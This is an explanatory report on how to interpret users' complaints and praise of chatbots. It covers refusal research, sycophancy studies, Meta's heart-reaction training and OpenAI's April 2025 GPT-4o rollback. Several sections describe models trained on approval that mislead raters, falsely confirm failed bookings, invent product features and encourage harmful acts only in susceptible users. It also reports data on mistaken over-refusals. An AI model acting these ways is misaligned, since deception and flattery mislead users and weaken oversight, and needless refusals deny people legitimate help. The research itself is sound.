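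Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts a troubled session as abandoned only if a model judged that the user had failed and the session produced no code. By that definition, novices abandoned 19 percent of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 percent. The definition excludes people who left with working code, but Anthropic could not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

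Some abandoned sessions are never recorded. Baumann and colleagues calculated how far their average success score, 73.2 out of 100, would fall if there were also unrecorded sessions that developers had abandoned and that would have scored zero. The average would be 65.9 if these made up 10 percent of all sessions, and 51.2 if they made up 30 percent.

A traveller misled about a country's visa rules may come back to complain after an airline refuses to let them board, but that could be weeks later, in a new conversation that nobody connects with the first. A reviewer who checked the original answer against those rules could have found the failure the day it was given.

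## Complaints about refusals, style and unwelcome answers

Many complaints are about responses that contain nothing false. The chatbot may have declined the request, written too much or told the user something unwelcome. Each of these can be a failure or the right response, and the complaint may read the same either way, so the reviewer needs evidence other than the user's annoyance.

### How people vote on refusals

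Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used 49,938 of these comparisons to measure how much people dislike refusals. Pasch included only single exchanges, because in longer conversations a user might be trying to get round a refusal. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them and used it to sort the rest. The classifier was right on 88 percent of the responses held out of training.

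The labels separate ethical refusals, where the chatbot cites harm, the law or propriety, from technical refusals, where it cites a system limit, such as having no access to the current gold price. Pasch also counted disclaimers, where the chatbot states a reservation but still answers.

| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
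| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

After adjusting for answer length and model, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Pasch suggests that people find technical limits understandable but feel judged by ethical refusals.

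A lost vote isn't quite a complaint, though, because someone who sees a refusal next to an answer usually prefers the answer, even if they would have accepted the refusal on its own. Refusals are also rare, making up 6 percent of the responses and, by the figures in the table, about 8 percent of the losses. Even strong dislike of refusals may therefore add little to a company's total complaints, and Liu and colleagues found refusals no more common before complaints than before other messages. Some users leave without complaining. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimates that for about half of the models with enough data for a precise figure, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation.

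### Right and mistaken refusals

Pasch also ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation filter, a program that detects hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and illegal activity. Seventy percent of the requests that had drawn an ethical refusal passed the filter. Many of these were trivial, such as asking for light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game, and refusing them was probably a mistake. But the filter covers only certain kinds of harm, so the 70 percent figure is not an error rate. A request for a stranger's home address, for example, might pass the filter and still deserve a refusal.

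Refusals of flagged requests won 11 percent of votes and lost 43 percent, while refusals of unflagged requests won 7 percent and lost 55 percent. Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. But the rival model is probably also more likely to refuse a flagged request, which leaves the voter with no answer to prefer and could also explain the difference. Consistent with this, ties were more common for flagged requests, at 45 percent compared with 38 percent. Refusals of flagged requests still lost about four times as often as they won, so votes are a poor guide to which refusals were right.

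An experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, supports the same point more directly. They wrote neutral-looking requests and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, a request for classic jokes came from either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group of people. The 480 participants took on these motives and rated 3,840 responses, which ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer.

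In a study by Zheng and colleagues, participants played users with either benign or malicious motives. Participants preferred the full answer whatever their motive, but those with a malicious motive reacted more negatively when the chatbot refused, so people were angrier about correct refusals than mistaken ones. The researchers could not confirm that participants stayed in role, but the result is a reason not to treat an angry complaint as a sign that the chatbot should have complied.

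A reviewer has to compare the request with the developer's stated policy, using only what the chatbot could have known at the time. Suppose a user asks how to get into someone else's email account, the chatbot refuses, and the user then explains that the account belonged to a parent who has died. The first refusal was still reasonable, because the chatbot couldn't have known this. But the second response is a failure if it repeats the refusal without mentioning that email providers may have a procedure for bereaved families.

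For a technical refusal, the reviewer instead needs to check whether the product could have done what the user asked. "I do not have access to real-time data" is a correct reply to a question about the gold price if the chatbot can't search the web, but a mistaken refusal if it can. The reviewer therefore needs to know which tools were available in that session. A refusal for lack of knowledge is harder to judge, because the alternative may have been a false answer. Nahar and colleagues found that their participants preferred false answers to refusals, and concluded that dissatisfaction alone is not enough reason to relax a refusal policy.

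Language models judge refusals differently than users do, which matters for companies that might want a model to make these decisions. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the Chatbot Arena pairs to two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and asked each to pick the better answer. Ethical refusals won 31 percent of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27 percent with Llama, compared with 8 percent with users. Part of the gap arises because the models declared far fewer ties, so wins per 100 losses is a better comparison.

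| Wins per 100 losses | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 109 | 105 | 109 |
| Technical refusal | 35 | 45 | 37 |
| Ethical refusal | 16 | 62 | 46 |

The models agreed closely with users about ordinary answers and fairly closely about technical refusals. They judged ethical refusals much more favorably than users did, probably because their developers had trained them to favor caution. Pasch calls this a moderation bias but takes no position on whether the users or the models were right. If a company used such a model to decide complaints about refusals, it would probably dismiss more of them than users would think fair, including some complaints about mistaken refusals.

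### Right refusals, badly worded

A chatbot can be right to refuse a request but word the refusal badly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of 3,200 responses, found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) describes refusals that open with an apology and then moralise. Users who asked an innocent question may object more to the moralising than to the refusal.

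The wording of a refusal affects how users rate it. Zheng and colleagues found that flat refusals drew the worst ratings, and that giving a reason or suggesting a safer topic helped somewhat. In the votes Pasch analyzed, longer ethical refusals and those that referred to the user's request did better than stock phrases. But explanations helped less when refusals were more frequent. Nahar and colleagues showed each person 18 responses. When two were refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. The same wording can therefore draw more complaints simply because the chatbot has been refusing more often.

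Users in Zheng and colleagues' experiment minded partial compliance least. In this approach, the chatbot gives general information on the topic, leaves out anything the user could act on and never mentions that it is holding something back. This drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal, but users may think they have received a full answer. If a company replaced flat refusals with partial compliance, complaints would probably fall even though the chatbot was withholding just as much. Any mistaken refusals would then be harder to find, because the users affected might not realise that the chatbot had refused.

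For these reasons, it helps to record separate judgments of each refusal's decision and its wording. When a chatbot correctly refuses a request but lectures the user, the wording needs fixing. Counting these cases with mistaken refusals may lead the team to make the chatbot comply with requests it should decline.

### Length, layout and confidence

Longer answers win more votes. In Pasch's analysis, which adjusted for which model wrote the answer, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the chance of winning. The other Pasch paper used the same votes without that adjustment, and its estimate was 11 points. The difference suggests that part of the apparent preference for length is a preference for certain models that happen to write more. Even the 8 points can't all be attributed to style, since a longer answer may also contain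 more useful information.

Pasch's finding seems to contradict the complaints Hong and colleagues collected, a third of which were about wordiness or repetition. Both can be true, because Pasch's figure is an average over all kinds of requests and is calculated as if every extra paragraph helps as much as the one before. Many answers may gain from more detail while a minority are far too long, and complaints come mainly from the people who received the long ones. The settings also differ. Someone comparing two models on a test site may be impressed by a thorough answer that they would find tiresome at work.

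Layout can also influence judges. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade essays that people had written with two versions of an AI assistant. Essays from one version had more visible headings and denser section marking, which affected the model's scores in ways that human ratings of the same essays did not explain. The researchers therefore removed all formatting before the final grading. The model's scores then showed no difference in organisation between the two groups, whereas people who read the formatted essays rated one group as better organised. The headings may have swayed these readers, or may have made the essays easier to follow.

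The evidence on confidence is less direct. Pasch's technical disclaimers include answers such as a predicted football line-up that begins with a caveat that nobody can be sure of it. After adjusting for length, these answers were 10 points less likely to win than ordinary ones. But chatbots often can't fully answer the questions that call for a disclaimer, so voters may have been reacting to gaps in the answers as much as to the hedging. Nahar and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with answers they rated as sounding more confident. Participants also rated true answers as sounding more confident than false ones, so accuracy may explain part of the link.

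Most style complaints are about answers with sound content, but sometimes the style itself makes the answer a failure. The clearest case is when the chatbot doesn't follow an instruction, such as when it writes two pages for a user who asked for two sentences. The instruction may be several messages back or in the user's saved settings, so a reviewer who reads only the last exchange can miss it. Sometimes the situation requires a certain style. A person who asks what to do about a pan of burning oil needs the first step in the first line, and someone who asks for text to paste into a plain web form can't use a table.

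Confident wording is a failure when the evidence doesn't support it. A chatbot that states next year's interest rate as a fact has misled the user, even if the figure later proves correct. A complaint that an answer was "wishy-washy" should also be checked against the evidence, because some questions have a definite answer that the chatbot should have given. If the conversation sets no limit, the content is usable, and the stated confidence fits the evidence, the complaint reflects a preference.

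### Correct answers that users reject

Researchers can measure how well ratings track the truth only if they have checked which answers are correct. Nahar and colleagues prepared a true and a false answer to each of 36 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, so that differences between topics would not distort the comparison. On five-point scales, participants rated the true answers about 0.8 points higher for accuracy and 0.75 points higher for satisfaction. Ratings therefore contain some information about correctness, but less from some people than from others. The satisfaction gap was 0.67 points among participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty, compared with 0.84 among those who tolerate it well.

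The researchers left out politics and religion, and their participants had no stake in the answers, whereas real users often do. Someone who hopes antibiotics will cure a cold may rate the correct answer, that they won't, below a false one. This can distort comparisons between topics. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask about antibiotics and 1,000 ask about a topic less prone to myths, and the chatbot answers all of them correctly. In the antibiotics group, 200 people disagree with the answer, compared with 20 in the other group. If 10 percent of those who disagree complain, and 0.5 percent of everyone else, the antibiotics answers draw 24 complaints and the others about 7. Complaint counts would then make the chatbot look more than three times as bad on antibiotics because more users are misinformed about them.

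The reviewer checks the disputed claim against a source that neither the user nor the chatbot supplied. Some complaints that look like stubbornness will be right, since users include doctors, engineers and people who witnessed the event in question. For health complaints, the reviewer also has to judge the general claim separately from the advice to the individual user. A standard dose can be correct for most adults but dangerous for someone who said earlier in the conversation that they have kidney disease.

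Political answers often mix facts with values. A party's vote count is a matter of record, and a user who rejects the official count has not shown that the answer failed. There is no agreed answer on whether the party's tax plan is fair, so the reviewer can only check whether the chatbot presented the main positions accurately and did what the user asked. Reviewers can limit the influence of their own political views by asking the chatbot the same question about a rival party and checking whether it applies the same standards.

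Criticism of the user's own work is similar. A reviewer can check a chatbot's claim that a grant application exceeds the funder's budget limit, but competent readers may disagree about whether the application's prose is flat. The reviewer can still ask whether the criticism refers to something in the text and whether the user wanted criticism at all. A user who asked only for a spelling check can reasonably object to criticism of the plot, even if it is perceptive.

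### Better work, lower ratings

People may also dislike help that improves their work. Kewenig and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research, asked 297 people to write two business briefs each with the help of GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used an ordinary chat window beside a document. The others used a version that made them plan first. They had to say who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, and were then given choices about the analysis and structure. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary chat window.

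| First brief | Ordinary assistant | Planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 16.4 minutes | 27.8 minutes |
| Mental load (1–10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Difference in quality (1–4) | – | +0.09 |
| Difference in rated helpfulness (1–5) | – | −0.34 |
| Difference in felt control (1–5) | – | −0.25 |

The gain in quality was small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a brief written with the planning assistant would score higher than one written without it about 58 percent of the time. Part of the advantage remained in the second brief, when nobody had the planning questions and both groups took about 11 minutes. Yet people who used the planning assistant had rated it less helpful than the other group rated their version. They could feel the extra effort, but they had seen only one version and couldn't compare their brief with anyone else's, so they couldn't tell that the effort had improved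 their writing.

Kewenig and colleagues did not register their plan for the experiment in advance, and the model that scored quality agreed only moderately with human raters. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs found a larger advantage, about 0.4 points in both tasks, but they saw the headings that the researchers had hidden from the model, which may explain some of the difference.

The low ratings were not necessarily a mistake either. The planning assistant took 11 more minutes to produce a slightly better brief, and someone with a deadline could reasonably prefer the quicker one. The ratings may accurately reflect how users felt about the extra time, even though they are a poor measure of writing quality. A company that chose between the two versions on ratings alone would pick the one that produced worse briefs, without learning that it had given up quality for speed.

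### When the user's dislike is the standard

All of this assumes that someone other than the user can judge whether a response was sound. That assumption is weak for matters of taste. If someone asks for a poem for their sister's wedding and finds the result cold, no expert can overrule them. The poem was meant to please them, so their thumbs-down isn't a false alarm even if the metre is correct.

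Many complaints that a reviewer would otherwise dismiss are valid labels of how well a response suited one person. About half of the negative comments that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined wouldn't help a chatbot serve other users, but could still help it serve the person who wrote them. A company that discards such complaints loses that information. If it adds them to the count of factual errors and unsafe answers, it can't tell whether a rise in the total comes from worse answers or from more requests for things judged by taste, such as poems.

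The user's authority also covers only matters of taste in the response. A person who finds an assessment of their business plan "too negative" can decide how gently they want to hear it, but disliking the assessment doesn't affect whether the plan's sales forecast is realistic. A reviewer can record the complaint about tone as a preference and check the forecast separately.

| Cause | Typical wording | Deciding check | Verdict |
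|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal because of possible harm | "Why won't you just tell me?" | Did the stated policy allow the request, given what the chatbot knew? | Failure if it did; otherwise sound |
| Technical refusal | "You did this yesterday" | Did the product have the tool or information it needed? | Failure if it did; otherwise sound |
| Right refusal, badly worded | "I'm not a criminal" | Does the wording accuse the user, or hide that the chatbot is withholding something? | Sound decision, faulty wording |
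| Broken instruction about style | "I said two sentences" | Is the limit in the conversation or the saved settings? | Failure |
| Dislike of the style | "Too many bullet points" | Is the content usable, with no limit broken? | Sound; record the preference |
| Too much or too little confidence | "You sounded so sure" | Does the evidence support the certainty expressed? | Failure if it doesn't |
| Unwelcome fact | "That's propaganda" | Does an independent source confirm the claim? | Sound if it does |
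| Criticism of the user's work | "You didn't understand my story" | Did the user want criticism, and does it fit the text? | Sound if both are true |
| Help that takes effort | "Just write it for me" | How do the result and the time compare with the quicker method? | May be sound, at a real cost to the user |
| Matter of taste | "This poem leaves me cold" | Is the user the only person the response had to please? | Valid label of a poor match for this user |

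## Why users approve of some failures

Users also give thumbs-ups and thanks for failed responses, mainly when they can't see the error, enjoy the response anyway, or rate it before seeing its consequences. These situations often overlap. For example, someone who asks whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner has nothing to check the answer against, likes being told they were right, and gives a thumbs-up well before they next see their family.

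### Errors that raters cannot see

People approve many wrong answers even when they are paid to catch them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 people to judge a small model's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it, and the judges then had three minutes with the passage to decide which was correct. They earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one.

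The researchers then trained the model to give answers that people would prefer, using a scoring program that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. After training, the judges approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges approved 70.2 percent of its answers, up from 46.7 percent. The judges' overall error rate rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The trained model had become better at quoting selectively, inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

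Something similar happened with programming. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, but they typically ran only two or three simple tests. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The share of its programs that the students approved then rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little gain in correctness, because faulty programs now passed the checks that students tend to make. The models were small and are now old, and more time would have helped the judges. But most chatbot users probably spend less than three minutes checking an answer, and nobody pays them for an accurate rating.

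Users can't detect some errors, however long they look. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a chatbot that books tickets through a tool whose output the user can't see. When the tool returned an error, simulated users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error and positive feedback if it falsely said the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might not discover the lie until they reached the airport.

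### Advice that takes the user's side

People rate advice more highly when it supports them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them.

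The table shows how much the supportive replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
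| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received a supportive one. The supportive replies scored higher but made people less willing to repair the relationship. Users of the supportive chatbot called it objective or unbiased about as often as users of the critical chatbot described theirs that way, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

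Quality ratings also depended on factors outside the text. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The replies were identical, but the first group rated their quality 0.64 points higher.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about failures. The imagined disputes could be judged against the forum's verdict, though a forum can be harsh, but the participants' own conflicts had no external standard. The researchers had asked for ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been in the right and deserved support. The critical chatbot was also instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so its lower ratings could partly reflect a dislike of unfair blame. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison because people often read neutral replies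 as agreement.

A neutral option would help distinguish liking praise from disliking blame. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a blind test in which people talk to sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose which one they would like to continue with.

Users may also recognise sycophancy without holding it against the chatbot. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots that the researchers had made more or less sycophantic, and they could easily tell the difference. They tended to trust a chatbot less if they found it obsequious (a correlation of about −0.3) and more if they found it excited (about 0.25). Seeing it as uncritically agreeable had almost no relation to trust. These are only correlations, but they suggest that users may distrust grovelling but not uncritical agreement. Complaints about flattery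 could therefore fall just because a chatbot's sycophancy has become subtler.

### Ratings given before the outcome

A user who rates advice immediately is rating how well they expect it to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. It can earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the difference between the two in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer, played by a larger language model, had to rely on what the chatbot said about them.

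The researchers scored each outcome by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, with the cheapest scoring highest. They then trained the chatbot on ratings customers gave at the end of the conversation, before knowing whether the purchase was suitable. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the average real value fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three sets had it when none did.

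In another version, customers learned whether the product met their needs before they rated the chatbot. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and real value. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained this way. The simulated customers depended unusually heavily on the chatbot, since a real shopper can look up a television's resolution. People asking about a contract or a medicine may have more trouble checking what they are told.

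Some consequences are too gradual for anyone to connect with a particular answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 chatbot sessions over three weeks and found the effect its title describes. Someone who finds a friend tiring is unlikely to go back and give a thumbs-down to a pleasant answer from days earlier.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

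To study how users rate risky conversations outside the laboratory, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each interaction by whether it risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Risky responses include confirming that the user is the victim of a conspiracy, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing a complete break-up message for the user to send. The model also checked for signs that the harm had occurred.

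| What the conversation contained | Positivity rate |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above the average for all rated interactions |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values | Below average |

The low ratings in the last row do not necessarily show that users correct their ratings once they have experienced the consequences. The model identified many of these cases because the user had expressed regret. Users who regret following Claude's advice are more likely to press thumbs-down, so low ratings are almost guaranteed in this group. The group leaves out people who regretted their actions but never returned to say so, and people who never connected the damage with the advice.

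The signs of false belief, by contrast, included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and actions based on the belief. A user could show either sign without being unhappy. Most of these users went on believing, so even a rating given after the consequences could be favourable.

Several limitations make it hard to conclude that users prefer risky responses. The researchers applied each rating to the whole conversation, so a user who pressed thumbs-up may have been grateful for something other than the risky response. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and they might have liked it just as much. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and Anthropic notes that they are more likely to do so when a conversation is unusually helpful or unusually bad. The researchers found the same pattern across all subject areas, so differences between those areas probably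 don't explain the result.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may also have a real and lasting wish to let Claude decide for them. A person who dreads writing to a landlord may be glad to have a finished letter and never regret sending it. The classification measures the potential for harm, so a highly rated conversation in the risky group isn't necessarily a failure. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about one in 2,000 and signs that users had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. They consider these rates lower limits because much of the harm wouldn't be visible in the conversation.

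The share of rated conversations that were risky rose during the year but stayed below 10 percent, perhaps because Claude or its users had changed. Claude may also have been making fewer basic mistakes, which would leave conversations about personal matters with a larger share of the ratings.

### Why more ratings do not help

Collecting more ratings reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that many users share. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on requests for personal advice. On average, 70 percent of raters give the candid version a thumbs-up, and 76 percent give the flattering version one. With 100 ratings of each, the candid version has about one chance in six of coming out ahead by luck. With 10,000 ratings of each, it has practically none. The company can then be confident that users prefer the flattering version, but if it wanted to know which version gives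 better advice, the extra ratings have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

Averaging feedback works best when users make different mistakes. If 1,000 travellers receive a false booking confirmation and none can see the tool's error message, their thumbs-ups contain no more information about the booking than a single one would. A larger log wouldn't provide the missing evidence, just as it doesn't for failures that users never flag.

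Judgements made with more information can reveal failures that users approve of. Wen and colleagues knew which answers about the passages were wrong because other readers had worked on the questions without a time limit. Liang and colleagues got more accurate ratings by waiting until the customer knew the outcome. Someone could check the booking chatbot's claims against the tool's records. A few hundred such checks would reveal more about the failure rate than millions of ratings from people who lack this information.

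### What Meta's hearts rewarded

Training a chatbot on users' reactions can show what those reactions reward, because the chatbot will change in whatever way earns more of them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message by holding a finger on it. The researchers trained a program on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained chatbots with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the hearts zero, moderate or strong weight. Each version answered at least a million requests from real users.

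| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Strong weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise was small in absolute terms, from 1,000 messages in a million receiving a heart to about 1,280, but the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The paper's figures contradict its introduction, which describes the rise as achieved while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The moderate version did less damage, but its benefit was less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 19 percent.

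The helpfulness score isn't a perfect standard either. It came from a program trained on the preferences of paid annotators, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators don't always want what users want, so some of the fall in the score could reflect that disagreement. Users often give a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most strongly trained chatbot began to say affectionate goodbyes to people who weren't leaving, which is harder to defend than the lower score. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them well and said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

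The extra goodbyes probably account for little of the increase. If messages containing "bye" had stayed twice as likely to get a heart, the extra ones would have raised the total by only about 2 percent. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The program that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users seldom like being refused. The researchers tried to filter these cases out of its training data, but this helped little. The program also distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual responses, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A rise in hearts is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has become more accurate.

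### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI relied partly on users' approval when it launched its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model generally did well in offline tests, which don't involve live users, and in the usual A/B test. But none of OpenAI's launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. The expert testers who felt that something was off were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

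The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

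In what it calls an "early assessment", OpenAI says that each of the changes in the update may have contributed to the problem, not only the new reward based on thumbs ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version of the update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more bluntly that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

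User feedback also helped to expose the fault. OpenAI monitored it, among other signals, in the two days after launch, and later thanked the people who had spoken up. OpenAI does not explain why users seemed to like the model in the A/B test but helped to reveal the problem soon afterwards. The test may have been too small to include many of the people who would object. Users may also enjoy flattery at first and find it irritating after many answers. And people who complain in their own words can describe faults that can't be recorded in a thumbs rating.

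OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over qualitative warnings even if the A/B results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it would do less for the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and remained pleased with the conversations.

### When only a few users are susceptible

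A chatbot can get high average ratings even when it harms a small group of users. Williams and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 model on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded it for sound advice, but a susceptible minority rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when this minority made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them to do harmful things, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

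Ratings would not reveal this, because both groups get the response they like. This chatbot would have a higher average rating than one that gave everybody sound advice, since the second chatbot would disappoint the susceptible 2 percent.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem when 2 percent of users were susceptible, with the trained model scoring no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking example, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot began trying to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

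A language model produced the feedback in the experiment, not real users. The researchers described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the result held without those descriptions. Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn to target people who reward harmful responses, but not how many such people there are. They argue that the risk is real as long as a small fraction of users give such feedback, which seems plausible given the Claude users who kept rating conversations highly after adopting false beliefs.

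### When praise is a good guide

Most positive feedback probably reflects something useful. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness scores generally rose together. Among messages that had received hearts, they found encouraging remarks and farewells, but also factual answers that users seemed to consider correct. Nahar and colleagues' participants also gave true answers higher satisfaction ratings than false ones. If a company knows only that users praised one of two responses, it should expect that one to be better.

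Meta also found that people who gave hearts or thumbs-ups were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, while those who gave thumbs-downs were less likely to be. This is weaker evidence of quality, because people who already like the product may be more willing both to praise it and to return. Flattery could also increase both praise and return visits, since Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies raised quality ratings and people's willingness to use the adviser again. So return visits can't show whether high ratings came from good advice or from flattery.

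The link between praise and helpfulness also weakens as a company trains more heavily for praise. Meta's moderate version lost 4 percent of its helpfulness score, and the strong version lost 16 percent. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people's approval was a poorer guide to correctness after training than before. A positivity rate of 90 percent is therefore less reassuring for a model trained on thumbs ratings than for one that wasn't.

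Other training signals can limit the pull towards flattery. Sharma and colleagues examined a reward model that Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite risky answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select the best. This barely changed the share of risky answers. The reward model did not reproduce the strong preference for risky conversations that raw ratings suggest, but it did not correct for it either.

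Some evidence also suggests that chatbots have not been growing steadily more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate how flattering different chatbots were, and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across its own model generations.

Praise is most informative when the user can check the response, has no stake in a particular answer and has already seen the result. Someone who asks for a formula, tries it in a spreadsheet and writes "that worked" has given fairly good evidence, though the formula may still fail on figures they haven't tried. For matters of taste, such as a wedding poem, pleasing the user is most of the goal. But if a chatbot says that a new lump is harmless and the user replies "thank you, that's such a relief", the thanks are no evidence that the chatbot was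 right.

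## How engineers sort driver takeovers, and what carries over

A driver-assistance system controls the car's speed, and often its steering, while the driver watches the road. Drivers sometimes take over because the system made a mistake, but they also do it to turn off the road, to go faster, to be careful, or because they feel uncomfortable. Takeovers are therefore noisy labels, like complaints about a chatbot, and engineers have to sort them to find the system's mistakes.

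### Why drivers take over

A driver's reason for taking over is hard to work out from recordings alone. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier attempts. One used a clustering program to divide 739 takeovers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive ones, which describes what drivers did but not why. The other sorted drivers' reasons for 428 disengagements into three classes, which roughly concern the route (strategic), a single move such as a lane change (manoeuvre) and moment-to-moment handling (control). Neither dataset included the drivers' own explanations.

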